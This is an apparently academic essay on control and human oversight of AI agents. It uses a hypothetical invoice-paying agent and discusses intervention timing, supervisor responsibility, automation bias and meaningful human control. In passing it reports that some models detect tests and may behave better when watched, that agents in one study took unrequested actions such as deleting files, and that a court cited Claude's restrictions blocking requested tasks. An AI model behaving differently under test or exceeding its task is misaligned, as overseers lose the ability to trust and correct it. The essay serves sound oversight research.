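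A spending cap that the provider builds into the invoice agent is a technical measure taken before deployment. The clerk's monitoring is a sociotechnical measure during use, and an audit committee's review of the year's losses is a governance measure after the event. In the invoice case, nearly all the protection came from two measures that work during use, the stop button and the clerk next to it. The firm had made a governance decision to let the agent enter and pay suppliers on its own, which the clerk could not undo on the day.

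Manheim and Homewood reserve the word "control" for technical and sociotechnical measures before or during use. They use "oversight" for governance measures and anything done after the event. Their sense of "oversight" is wider than the usual one, so the "oversight" promised in a contract might be a clerk at a screen who can stop a payment, or merely an annual review, which cannot.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines being in control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and argues that control is always relative to who has it and at what level. In the paper's example, a delivery company uses routes, schedules and bonuses to control whether parcels arrive on time, but it does not steer the trucks. A driver controls the truck but did not design its brakes, and can only check them, use them or report a fault. If bad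 weather closes a road, the driver can no longer reach the address by truck, but the company may still deliver the parcel by other means.

The wholesale firm could likewise lose control of individual payments but keep control of its finances, if it had capped the agent's daily spending at a sum it could afford to lose. The clerk could have full control of the stop button but no say in whether the agent adds suppliers by itself. The question "Was the agent under control?" can therefore have several correct answers, so an assessor should say which person and which level each answer is about.

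The definition Chin and colleagues use is too broad for testing a machine, because a company can meet its delivery goals without being able to stop any particular truck. Their idea of levels is still useful because it rules out two excuses. A firm cannot clear itself by showing that it never handled the payments, because it set the conditions under which the clerk worked. If it paid the clerk a bonus for settling invoices quickly, it also gave the clerk a reason not to press stop. A clerk who ignored an obvious alert, in turn, cannot use the firm's power over the accounts department as a complete defence.

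### Listing the control points and their holders

Next, the assessor lists every control point, who holds it and what the holder can see. For the invoice agent, the list might look like this.

| Holder | Control points | What the holder sees | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Can cut off access to the model, if it hosts the model itself | No payments | Would halt the agent for every customer |
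| Provider | Software updates; a remote off switch, if it kept one | Error reports, but no payments | Cannot tell which payments are false |
| Firm (deployer) | Spending caps, the agent's permissions, its bank login | Full logs, with account numbers | Someone has to read the logs |
| Clerk (supervisor) | Stop button | Suppliers' names and amounts | Cannot hold a single payment |
| Bank | Freezing or recalling a transfer | Account numbers | Has no copy of the order or the invoice |

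The bank does not build, supply, deploy or supervise the agent, so a list of only those four roles would omit it. Yet it may hold the most useful control point, because it can act on money that has already left the firm. No single holder in the table can both see the fraud and stop the agent immediately, unless someone at the firm is reading the logs.

A control point should go on the list only if its holder can use it under current settings. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it will do. Their example is a heating system that is powerful enough for the room but whose settings never let it run at full power. Similarly, the firm's connection to its bank may support recalls that nobody in the IT department enabled. The provider would describe the agent as having a recall function, but the clerk would find on the day of the theft that it does not work.

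A deployer may not see it as purely a gain in safety when more parties hold more control points over an AI system. Litigation between Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and the US Department of War shows why. In late 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove its restrictions on how the department could use Claude and permit all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. The department then designated the company a supply chain risk and excluded Claude from its systems.

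In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026), two of three judges upheld the exclusion on 25 September. The majority cited restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. It also cited a dispute about whether the contract barred the use of Claude in a military operation then under way. This had left the department uncertain whether Claude "would perform as needed and intended". Anthropic intended the restrictions to prevent misuse, but the department saw a risk that Claude might not carry out tasks during an operation.

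The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued a month earlier in a parallel case under a different statute, sets out undisputed facts about how much control Anthropic had kept. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. The version for national security users has only a monitor that records risk scores. Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the monitor cannot affect what the model does. The ban on the two uses was purely contractual, and Anthropic could not enforce it technically or directly see how the department used the model.

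The government at first relied on the idea that Anthropic kept backdoor access to the deployed model, but later backed away from it. Miller and Swift (2026), writing for the legal news service MLex, report that Anthropic also told the appeals court that it had no access after deployment and no "kill switch". So Anthropic could not control the model while it was running. Its influence came from what it had trained the model to refuse and what the department had agreed to in the contract.

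An assessor should therefore record three things separately:

- a switch that the developer can use now
- a restriction that takes effect through training, without anyone deciding anything at the time
- a contract term that works only if the deployer obeys it

After a system causes harm, the questions a developer faces depend on how it could control the system. If it had a working switch, it may have to explain why it did not use the switch. If it relied on training, it has to explain the training. If it had only a contract term, it could have objected or stopped supplying the system, but it could not have stopped the system when the harm occurred.

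The judges disagreed about how the law should treat restrictions that a contractor openly enforces. The statute in the appeals case covers the risk that someone may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product to disrupt its use. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson's dissent, which argued that this does not include "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". The California court found the parallel designation unlawful. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as ongoing in November.

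Even a small firm faces this conflict of interests. If the provider keeps a remote off switch for the invoice agent, it can stop a fraud it learns about from another customer, but it can also stop the firm's payments during a dispute over fees, or by mistake. The firm may reasonably refuse the switch, but it should then expect less help from the provider in an emergency and can hardly blame the provider later for not intervening.

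### Comparing time to harm with time to intervene

A control point is useless if the harm is done before anyone can use it. Manheim and Homewood describe this as a speed mismatch. Control fails when harm happens faster than the control system can react or, where people are involved, faster than they can understand the situation and react.

A short calculation makes the comparison concrete. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose the firm has added an alert for changed bank details, and an outsider sends a large batch of forged invoices. The agent releases a payment every 2 seconds. The alert appears 5 seconds after the first false payment, the clerk takes 40 seconds to notice it, read it and press the button, and the agent takes 3 seconds to stop. The number of false payments that leave is about

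$$\frac{5 + 40 + 3}{2} = 24$$

If the bank transfers money instantly and irrevocably, the firm has lost all 24 payments, even though the alert, the clerk and the button all worked. If the bank instead settles payments at the end of the day and accepts recalls until then, the clerk still stops the agent after 48 seconds, but the firm recalls all 24 payments that afternoon. With the same model, clerk and button, the agent is controllable for the purpose of preventing theft only in the second setting.

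With the same invented numbers, an assessor can work out which changes would help.

| Arrangement | Seconds until the agent stops | False payments lost |
|---|---|---|
| Instant transfers, as above | 48 | 24 |
| Clerk phones the supplier before pressing stop, taking 10 minutes instead of 40 seconds | 608 | 304 |
| Clerk reacts in 10 seconds | 18 | 9 |
| Alert stops the agent without the clerk | 8 | 4 |
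| Every payment waits 60 seconds, and the stop also freezes waiting payments | 48 | 0 |
| Bank settles at the end of the day, and the firm recalls the payments | 48 | 0 |

With instant transfers, no clerk could save all the money, because the first false payment leaves before the alert appears. Even a fully automatic stop loses four payments. A one-minute wait before each payment loses none, and the agent can still make as many payments in a day because each one only leaves a minute later. A provider that responds to the theft by recommending a more alert clerk is therefore recommending a remedy that cannot work. Since the wait would have caused little disruption, whoever could have introduced it bears more responsibility than the clerk.

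Understanding a problem can take much longer than reacting to it. The clerk can read an alert in seconds, but needs a phone conversation to find out whether a supplier really has changed banks. Manheim and Homewood give the more extreme example of language models that change the code of complex software. Even its programmers often do not understand the effects of a change, so they can test changes but cannot meaningfully oversee them in real time. For invoices, the firm could tell the clerk to stop first and phone afterwards, but every false alarm would then delay payments to honest suppliers too.

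Average times can make an arrangement look safer than it is. The one-minute wait works if the clerk takes 40 seconds to respond, but at 53 seconds the first false payment goes out, and if the clerk is at lunch, hundreds do. The firm should plan for the slowest response it can reasonably expect, including at night if the agent runs at night. How often the firm checks also matters. Chin and colleagues point out that a heating system may fail to keep a room warm if its thermostat runs only once a day, since the room can cool too far between measurements. Similarly, end-of-day settlement protects the firm only if someone checks for alerts before the end of the day.

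Recalls also depend on the firm knowing which payments to recall. Manheim and Homewood suggest a rough measure for cases where nothing better exists, which multiplies the rates of coverage, detection and remediation. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the alert covers 90 per cent of payments, detects 80 per cent of the false ones among them, and that the bank recovers 95 per cent of those:

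$$0.90 \times 0.80 \times 0.95 \approx 0.68$$

The firm would then lose about a third of the false payments even if the bank cooperated. The agent is controllable only for payments that trigger an alert, and the recall function makes no difference to the rest. A longer settlement period also does not help with harms that cannot be recalled, such as the agent emailing suppliers' bank details to a stranger.

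### Testing the intervention functions

The calculation assumes that the controls work as their labels suggest, so someone has to test them. In August, DIN, the German standards body, published *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of a draft European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, and invited comments until 7 October. DIN sells the full text, but the contents page is free and lists four functions for the people who intervene: disregard, override, reverse and safe state transition. A firm cannot learn from these headings what it must do to conform, but their ordinary meanings are enough to plan a trial with harmless invoices and a bank account that the firm owns.

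To *disregard* an output is to take no notice of it. A person can easily disregard a chatbot's advice by reading it and doing nothing. But if a clerk ignores an invoice agent that pays unless someone stops it, the payment goes through. A tester can check for this by giving the agent a test invoice, doing nothing further and seeing whether the money stays in the account. If the money leaves, the agent has no disregard function, and the provider can add one only by making the agent wait for approval.

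To *override* an agent is to replace its decision with one's own. The tester changes "pay" to "hold", or restores a supplier's old bank details, and then waits, because the agent may read the same forged email again in its next run and put the false details back. An override that lasts only ten minutes may work in a demonstration without preventing the theft.

*Reversing* a decision means undoing its effects. Testers should recall payments of different ages, for example after a minute, an hour and a day, to find out when recall stops working. They should also check that everything else has returned to its earlier state. If the firm recovers the money but leaves the outsider's account number in the supplier's record, the payment for the next genuine invoice will go to the outsider.

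To test the *safe state*, the tester presses stop in the middle of a batch. A button that only prevents new approvals may leave dozens of approved payments in a queue, in which case the one-minute wait in the table would not help. After a restart, the agent should not pay any invoice twice or miss one. The firm also needs a way to pay urgent bills by hand while the agent is stopped, since an unpaid electricity bill, for example, can also cause harm.

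The draft's contents list also includes headings, all under risk management, on the timeframe for reaction, overload and cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. That seems the right place for them, because a firm should deal with these problems before anyone starts supervising the system. Overload deserves its own test, because a clerk who handles one test alert in 40 seconds may take far longer over each one when twenty arrive together. This delay would add to the human failings that affect supervision even at a normal pace.

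When transfers are instant, a human cannot intervene in time to stop the invoice agent. Manheim and Homewood compare such systems with fuel injection in a car, which works too quickly for anyone to oversee. Engineers set its limits in advance and the control system enforces them. This works because the engineers can specify every situation in which the limits must apply. The firm can also set some limits in advance, such as blocking all payments to new accounts, but it cannot write a rule that recognises every well-made forgery.

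DIN lists three categories of oversight measures: retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. If payments are final within seconds, retrospective review can find the theft but not prevent it, and the other two come too late for at least the first payment. The firm can then slow payments down, block risky ones automatically, accept the possible loss if it is small enough, or not let the agent pay anyone. Manheim and Homewood hold that whoever develops or deploys a system has to make the case that its supervision is sufficient for the risk, and that stating that a human is in the loop is not enough. They are right to place the burden there, because the clerk did not choose the bank or set the agent's speed.

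### When a passed test no longer applies

A test result applies to the system and setting that the firm tested, and firms change both. The simplest change is to permissions. If the firm lets the agent release a payment every half second, the agent releases 96 false payments instead of 24 in the same 48 seconds, even though the model, the button and the clerk are unchanged. If the firm also allows the agent to send emails, the payment trials don't cover the new ways in which it can do harm.

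Control can also fail when people use an unchanged system for something new, even if it behaves exactly as it did in the test. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a self-driving car whose safety depends on a passenger who can take over when heavy rain blocks its sensors. Children can't do this. Another car may pull over and wait for instructions when something goes wrong, which works only if someone notices. If a company uses that car for deliveries with nobody inside, it may wait by the road for a long time.

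A system that keeps learning can change after it has been tested. Suppose an agent that checks invoices learns from a clerk's corrections, and the clerk has released a dozen held payments to one honest supplier. The agent may stop raising alerts about that supplier, which saves the clerk work but means it could miss a fraudulent invoice copied from the supplier's. A model developer can cause a similar change suddenly by replacing the model with a newer version. Some models can also detect that they are probably being tested, so their good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how they will behave in use.

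Retesting everything every day would be impractical, so it is better to write down what each result depends on. Manheim and Homewood propose a form that records the method of supervision, its timing and type, the risks it addresses, the people involved, the conditions under which it is feasible, the ways it can fail and the plan for reviewing it. For the invoice agent, the recorded conditions could be that the bank settles at the end of the day and accepts recalls until then, that someone checks the alerts before settlement, and that the agent releases at most one payment every two seconds.

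Such an entry helps assign responsibility as well as improve safety. If the firm switches to instant transfers in March and loses money to forged invoices in April, the record shows that the test stopped applying in March. The manager who approved the switch without a new test is then more accountable than the clerk who pressed the button after 40 seconds.

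## Judging whether the human supervisor had control

Whether the clerk in the invoice case had control, and so should be held responsible for the stolen money, depends on what the clerk could see and do at the time. Many people would say the clerk was in control because the firm had provided a screen, a stop button and the job of using them. That is sometimes right, but experiments suggest that even willing supervisors miss a great deal.

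### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers describe a supervisor's position relative to a loop, the cycle in which a system takes in information, decides and acts. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) summarises the usual terms. A human *in the loop* takes an active part in the cycle. A human *on the loop* supervises and steps in only when necessary. When the human is *out of the loop*, the system runs without direct human input or intervention.

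The invoice agent makes payments by itself while the clerk watches, so the clerk is on the loop. If the agent waited for the clerk's approval before each payment, the clerk would be in the loop. If the clerk goes to lunch and the agent keeps paying, the clerk is out of the loop until they come back.

The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" describe a supervisor's position in a process, not how much control the supervisor has. A clerk in the loop who sees only names and amounts will approve a well-forged payment request. A clerk on the loop may catch the same forgery if the payment is held for a day and the screen shows that the bank account has changed.

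### Reasons to hold the supervisor responsible

Someone who has lost money needs a person to turn to. Hundreds of people in several companies may have shaped the model and the screen, but the duty roster shows who was at the desk on Tuesday afternoon. The clerk's duty is also clear, because the firm gave the clerk the job of stopping bad payments and the clerk accepted it. People who expect to answer for a mistake may also take more care to avoid it.

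The argument from incentives gets weaker as the system gets better. Suppose that a careful check costs the clerk effort worth $c$, that a share $p$ of payments is false, and that a check always exposes a false payment. The clerk pays a penalty $L$ for each false payment that slips through. Checking is worth the clerk's while only if

$$pL > c, \quad \text{that is,} \quad L > \frac{c}{p}$$

If checking a payment takes a clerk €1 worth of effort and one payment in 100 is false, the penalty for missing a false payment must exceed €100 to make checking worthwhile. If one in 10,000 is false, the penalty must exceed €10,000, which few firms could take from a clerk's wages. Rewards have the same problem. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who conclude that the pay needed for consistent oversight rises sharply as AI becomes more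 reliable.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, offer a more precise test than asking who was watching. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and hold that a supervisor is effective if and only if the supervisor has:

- *causal power*: the ability to make a sufficient difference to the system or its effects
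- *epistemic access*: sufficient knowledge of the situation, including the risk and an action that would reduce it
- *self-control*: the ability to decide on any available course of action and follow it through
- *fitting intentions*: the aim of reducing the risk, with suitable regard for other interests

They argue that meeting the first three conditions is necessary and sufficient for moral responsibility. An effective supervisor is then a morally responsible one who also has fitting intentions. A clerk who takes a bribe from the outsider and lets the false invoices through is fully responsible but an ineffective supervisor.

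The formula also implies that if the clerk meant to do the job properly but could not supervise effectively, the clerk must have lacked power, knowledge or self-control. In that case, the clerk was not morally responsible for the failure.

On its own, this test excuses some people too easily. A clerk who skipped the training session also lacks knowledge, but is at fault for lacking it. The solution is to apply the same three conditions to the earlier choice to skip the session. The clerk could have attended, knew about the session and was free to go, and is therefore responsible for skipping it and perhaps for what followed.

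"Responsible" here means something close to what Porter and colleagues call attributable. It does not yet imply blame, and a clerk who stops a fraud is responsible for that too. People can meet the conditions to different degrees, and several people can meet them for the same risk, so showing that the clerk was responsible would not clear the firm.

### The clerk under the four conditions

The stop button worked, so the clerk had causal power over every payment that had not yet left. With instant transfers, though, the clerk could not have stopped the first false payment. Sterz and colleagues use the term *pseudo-option* for a choice that only seems to make a difference, such as pressing a broken stop button. They distinguish it from an option that is real but unattractive. Stopping the agent was unattractive because it would have left honest suppliers unpaid. That may explain why the clerk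 hesitated, but the clerk still had the power to do it.

The clerk falls short most clearly on knowledge, because the screen did not show bank accounts. The clerk knew how to stop the agent but could not tell when to do so. Users of real agents face similar screens. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 cases the prompt showed the user a command but not what the command would do to the files. In 80 cases users had switched on automatic approval, because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session.

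Self-control fails if the job is so dull that a normal person cannot keep paying attention. Watching thousands of genuine invoices go by to catch one forgery a year is probably such a job. But a clerk whose mind drifts after four hours at the screen is different from one who spends the afternoon watching films, because the second clerk chose to stop supervising.

Nothing suggests that the clerk wanted the fraud to succeed. A firm can still undermine an honest supervisor's intentions, for example by paying a bonus for speed. Accountability can have the same effect. Sterz and colleagues suggest that supervisors who must file a report after every override may leave a wrong output alone if they think they could not justify changing it.

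So the clerk was not morally responsible for failing to stop the first false payments, mainly because the clerk lacked the necessary knowledge. That could change during the same fraud. If the real supplier rang on Monday to ask why its money had not arrived, and the clerk let the agent run until Thursday, the clerk met all three conditions from Monday onwards. An investigator should therefore apply the test to each stage of the incident separately.

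### How often supervisors catch errors

One could object that a better clerk would have noticed something. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how well people supervise an AI agent that writes code. Each of 36 participants with at least basic programming skills completed six tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct. In two it failed visible checks, and a comment explained the problem. In the other two it contained a *silent defect*, meaning it broke a requirement but passed the checks. The instructions warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functions.

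Participants easily noticed the visible failures, but they found and fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects. After 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. Those who solved a task spent an average of 10.8 minutes on it, while those who missed the defect spent 5.8 minutes. The seven advanced programmers did better but still missed about four in ten defects.

A recent failure seemed to make people more careful for a short time. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but they fit the account of a participant in the preliminary interviews, who said that discovering an AI had cited a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it".

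Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied a task closer to the clerk's. People from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Eleven of the agent's 18 actions were necessary for its assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group of 34 people had to approve or refuse every action, and they approved 96 of the 238 unrequested actions, or 40 per cent.

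Some of these approvals were fairly harmless. Thirty of the 34 people let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers might want anyway. Without that action, the share falls to 32 per cent. But 11 people approved the lounge pass, and 12 let the agent permanently delete an old timesheet. The group averaged about eight seconds per decision and reported a high level of control.

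Neither experiment put real money at risk or used professional supervisors. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) makes a related criticism of the whole field, that most controlled studies use artificial checking tasks and research has barely begun on how people oversee AI at work. The results therefore don't show that an accounts clerk would miss 60 per cent of forgeries, or 32 per cent. The more useful finding is that people felt confident or in control while they were missing errors, so a clerk's sincere statement that "I was checking everything" is weak evidence of whether the clerk had control.

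### Automation bias and lost skill

One reason for such misses is *automation bias*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. People may overlook a problem because the system did not flag it, or follow its wrong advice. The clerk in the invoice case was mainly at risk of the first error, because the agent treated the forged invoices as ordinary.

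Sterz and colleagues note that it is rational to turn one's attention elsewhere when a system nearly always works, so the bias is not simply laziness. If nothing bad happens for some time, people may slip into what the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey call "learned carelessness". The safety report describes an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when doing so took extra work.

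In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong score, either too harsh or too lenient, and randomly labelled the score as a human's or an AI's. According to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, more than 1,300 Greek teachers took part. They corrected lenient scores at similar rates whatever the label, but were less likely to correct a harsh score if they believed it came from an AI. For harsh scores, the AI label widened the grading fairness gap, the researchers' measure of how unfair a teacher's revised mark remained, by 22 per cent. Younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology deferred most, so a firm that puts its most enthusiastic AI user in charge of an agent may be choosing the wrong person.

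The size of the effect varies. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, found automation bias in its purest form in only about 7 per cent of cases. The pathologists were reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their own first assessment, even when the AI was right. Making that assessment first probably protected them. Sterz and colleagues mention a possible safeguard in which supervisors see the AI's output only after making up their own minds. This would work if the clerk checked a sample of invoices, but checking all of them this way would mean doing the agent's whole job first.

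Supervisors can also lose the ability to judge. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". As Dissanayake and colleagues summarise her point, automating routine work turns people into supervisors while taking away the experience they need to intervene when the automation fails. A clerk who used to enter every supplier by hand would know which ones never change banks. After three years of watching the agent do it, the clerk may have forgotten, and a successor would never have learned. Diligence cannot make up for this, because the agent now does the work that gave the clerk practice.

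### The moral crumple zone

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term *moral crumple zone* for a human who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the human protects the technology and the organisations behind it. The best-known example is the safety driver of a self-driving test car.

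Chiodo and colleagues describe two less familiar cases. In April 2025, two men allegedly carried firearms into the Melbourne Cricket Ground, where an AI scanner picks out visitors for guards to search by hand. Early suspicion fell on human error in the manual search. But the guards had to search many people quickly, nearly all of them unarmed. They may have been tired, and may have stopped trusting the scanner after repeated false alarms. Such distrust is the opposite of automation bias, but either can cause guards to miss a weapon.

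The second case, the Notre-Dame fire of April 2019, did not involve AI. The detection system sent the monitoring office a fire alert that did not give the exact location. The employee on duty was working alone on his third day. He had to phone a guard to check the attic, a six-minute climb, but the guard went to the attic of the building next door. The employee rang his manager, who did not answer at first. More than half an hour passed between the first detection and the call to the fire brigade.

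Perhaps the employee should have called the fire brigade at once, and Chiodo and colleagues list "lacking courage" among the failures. But they also list the vague message, the missing training, the slow procedure and the French practice of never letting alarms alert the fire brigade automatically, none of which he had chosen. An inquiry that starts with the last person to act can easily miss failures like these. Under Sterz and colleagues' conditions, the employee had some causal power because he had a telephone, but he knew very little about what was happening.

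### Influence and attribution in human-in-the-loop designs

Chiodo and colleagues also try to measure how much a design lets the human contribute. They use a tool from the theory of computation called an oracle machine, a program that can stop at certain points, put a question to an outside source and continue with the answer. Here the outside source is a human. They call a question *real* only if different answers can lead to different results. The human can always order an emergency stop, but this does not count as a different result. That gives three designs:

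| Design | Real questions to the human | Chiodo and colleagues' example: planning a car journey | The same design for invoices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None; the human can only let the machine finish or stop it | Take the proposed route or ignore it | The clerk watches and can press stop |
| Endpoint action | One, at the end; the answer is the result | Choose among several routes | The clerk chooses to pay, hold or send back each invoice |
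| Involved interaction | More than one, with no limit fixed in advance | Say "I want to visit my sibling" and answer questions about timing, luggage and company | The agent asks the clerk about the order, the supplier and the new account as it works |

In mathematical terms, trivial monitoring is a total function, so the machine computes a result without needing the human. The other two designs correspond to a many-one reduction and, for involved interaction, a Turing reduction. Both are ways of solving a problem with outside help, but a Turing reduction can solve more problems with the same helper. Chiodo and colleagues therefore see the greatest potential for safety in involved interaction, where the human can contribute judgement and spot problems before the machine finishes.

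Chiodo and colleagues argue that as a human shapes more of an AI's work, it inevitably becomes harder to say which of the human's answers, if any, caused a failure. Each real question the machine asks adds branches to the tree of possible computations, which makes the result harder to predict, and they equate predicting what will happen with explaining what has happened. Even complete logs may not help, because each answer changes the machine's next question, which in turn changes how the human sees the case. With endpoint action, by contrast, the human mainly decides whether to use the AI and whether to accept its output, and an investigator can examine those two decisions.

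The trade-off is real but probably avoidable in many cases, because what nobody could predict can often be explained afterwards. Nobody can predict a game of chess, but a good player can often find the losing move in the record. If the log shows that the agent asked whether the supplier had confirmed its new account, and that the clerk answered "yes" without ringing the supplier, responsibility is easy to attribute. The argument for a trade-off is more convincing for open-ended work, such as a report that a person and a language model have rewritten together forty times.

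The word "trivial" can also mislead. A stop button adds nothing to the calculation, but stopping the system is the right response to a fraud. A person at the end of the process is easy to identify, but that does not make them the right person to blame. Chiodo and colleagues warn courts against treating the human as a default scapegoat in any of the three designs.

### Restricting the supervisor's choices

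If supervisors make mistakes, software could remove their worst options. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects a supervisor's sense of responsibility. Each of the 274 participants watched ten 40-second videos from a simulated delivery drone. In each video, the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather, and a sound announced that the participant should take over. Ten seconds later the screen showed six possible actions, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

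A simulated AI greyed out actions that it classed as unsafe, leaving participants with six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on their group. In the first nine videos, the AI never greyed out the correct action. In the last video, every action led to a crash, so that every participant experienced at least one crash. Participants then rated their own responsibility, the AI's and the developer's on seven-point scales.

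People with a single option felt less responsible than those in each of the other groups. They also felt they had known less and contributed less to the outcome. The groups with two, four and six options did not differ significantly. Ratings of the developer did not change. The abstract also reports no change in ratings of the AI, but the detailed results show a significant difference between the groups with one and six options.

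Participants with one option made better decisions than the rest, but cutting the choice from six actions to four or two did not significantly improve safety. The software therefore improved the results only when it left participants almost nothing to decide. They could still reject the single action, but participants in all groups rejected every option in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions, probably because doing nothing could not save the drone.

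Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without reducing people's sense of responsibility, provided that a meaningful choice remains. They warn that designers might leave in a fake choice to preserve that sense of responsibility. Their last video shows how well this could work. None of the actions could have prevented the crash, but participants with several options, who had no way of knowing this, felt more responsible than those with one. Feeling responsible is therefore not evidence of having had causal power, and a clerk who says "It was my fault" after a theft may be mistaken.

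The participants were not trained drone supervisors and nobody could get hurt, so these feelings may be stronger or weaker in real drone supervision. The dilemma would remain, because if the software is reliable enough to leave the human only one option, the human adds little. If it is not, it may remove the option that would have saved the drone, and then it would be unreasonable to hold the human responsible.

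### What better-designed oversight can fix

Defenders of human oversight can reply that this evidence shows problems with how the supervisor's job and screens are designed, not with supervisors themselves. Gaube and colleagues break the job into parts that a firm can improve. Monitoring requires that the right information is available and that the supervisor notices it and interprets it correctly. Intervention requires that the supervisor has the authority and skill to act, and that a feasible action exists.

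For the invoice agent, the firm could show the clerk the bank account and the date it last changed, highlight recent changes, and train the clerk on old forgeries. It could also authorise the clerk to hold a single payment for a day without asking a manager. These measures would supply most of the knowledge and power that the clerk lacked.

Gaube and colleagues also divide oversight into at least three layers. *Real-time* oversight covers individual outputs, *systemic* oversight involves looking for patterns and changing the system or how people use it, and *compliance* oversight involves enforcing rules and contracts. The clerk might see nothing odd in one new bank account, while a technician who reviews the month's data notices that nine suppliers have changed banks. Writing these roles down makes it harder to put all the blame on the clerk. When Gaube and colleagues tried their template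 on a hiring system, they found a risk that two official overseers would each leave the work to the other.

This is a good answer to the complaint that supervisors lack information and authority, and it helps define the effective oversight that laws such as the EU AI Act require for some systems. It works less well against inattention and overconfidence. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new interface that set out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not improve meaningfully.

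Filtering did not solve the problem in Yan's experiment either. In a second group, a model handled some actions itself and referred the rest to the human, including all seven unrequested ones. People still approved 46 per cent of the unrequested actions. People in a third group set their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions referred to them. In total, 60 per cent of the unrequested actions went through, more than with no rules.

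Better interfaces cannot remove every limit on human oversight. Gaube and colleagues accept that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring, that explanations do not guarantee understanding, and that using AI can erode the expertise needed to oversee it. Firms can slow the loss of skill by having clerks process some invoices themselves, but they then give up part of the saving that led them to buy the agent. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people must assess agents while they run, because reviewing outputs alone cannot reliably catch their errors. But Gaube and colleagues think that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems of many interacting agents, and that these systems may need guardrails before deployment, which clerks cannot install.

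Even a badly equipped supervisor is usually still responsible for reporting problems. In Gaube and colleagues' framework, a supervisor who cannot reduce a risk can pass a warning to another layer. Suppose the clerk noticed in January that the screen did not show bank accounts, understood that this made forgeries impossible to spot, and told nobody. The clerk had the power, the knowledge and the self-control to write an email, and is responsible for not writing it. If the clerk did write it and the manager left the screen as it was, the manager must answer for that decision.

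## Tracing control to designers and organisations

A manager who ignored the clerk's warning about the screen may never have touched the stop button, and nor may the finance director who bought the invoice agent or the engineer who decided what it would check. Months before the theft, these people settled most of what the agent would do on the day, but none of them was watching when it happened. Defenders of *meaningful human control* argue that such people can still be in control, because they hold that a system is under control when it responds to the relevant human reasons and its behaviour traces back to a person who understands it.

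### From autonomous weapons to a general account

The term comes from Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper about weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. Article 36 is a British organisation that works for legal limits on weapons. The British government had told parliament that its weapons would always be under human control. But in a 2011 document, the Ministry of Defence wrote that going from a drone that reports targets to one that fires on them without human approval was "only a small technical step", and thought this could be legal. Somebody always sets some limits on a weapon's mission, so a promise of human control that doesn't specify how much control rules out very little.

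Article 36 asked for meaningful human control over each attack. Under its proposal, the operator and the planners need enough information about the target area, why the system suggested a target, and the likely effects. A person must start the attack with a deliberate act, and the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. In a later briefing for members of parliament, Article 36 (2015) added that control must be more than pressing a button in response to a computer prompt.

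Many governments welcomed the phrase, but it left room for disagreement. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, described two readings in *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014). Some people would require an operator who monitors the weapon and makes every critical decision. Others would accept a predictable, well-designed weapon with no human in the loop for each attack. Liu and Xu (2025) report in *Human-controllable AI* that the concept still has no universally accepted definition and is not part of international humanitarian law.

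Much later work builds on the account that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven developed in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They wanted conditions that designers of civilian systems could use too. They argue that being present is not enough for control, because a person at the controls may lack information or options. Making a causal difference is not enough either, because the person may misjudge what the system can do. They also argue that someone can be in control from a distance, even with many machines and other people in between.

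### Guidance control

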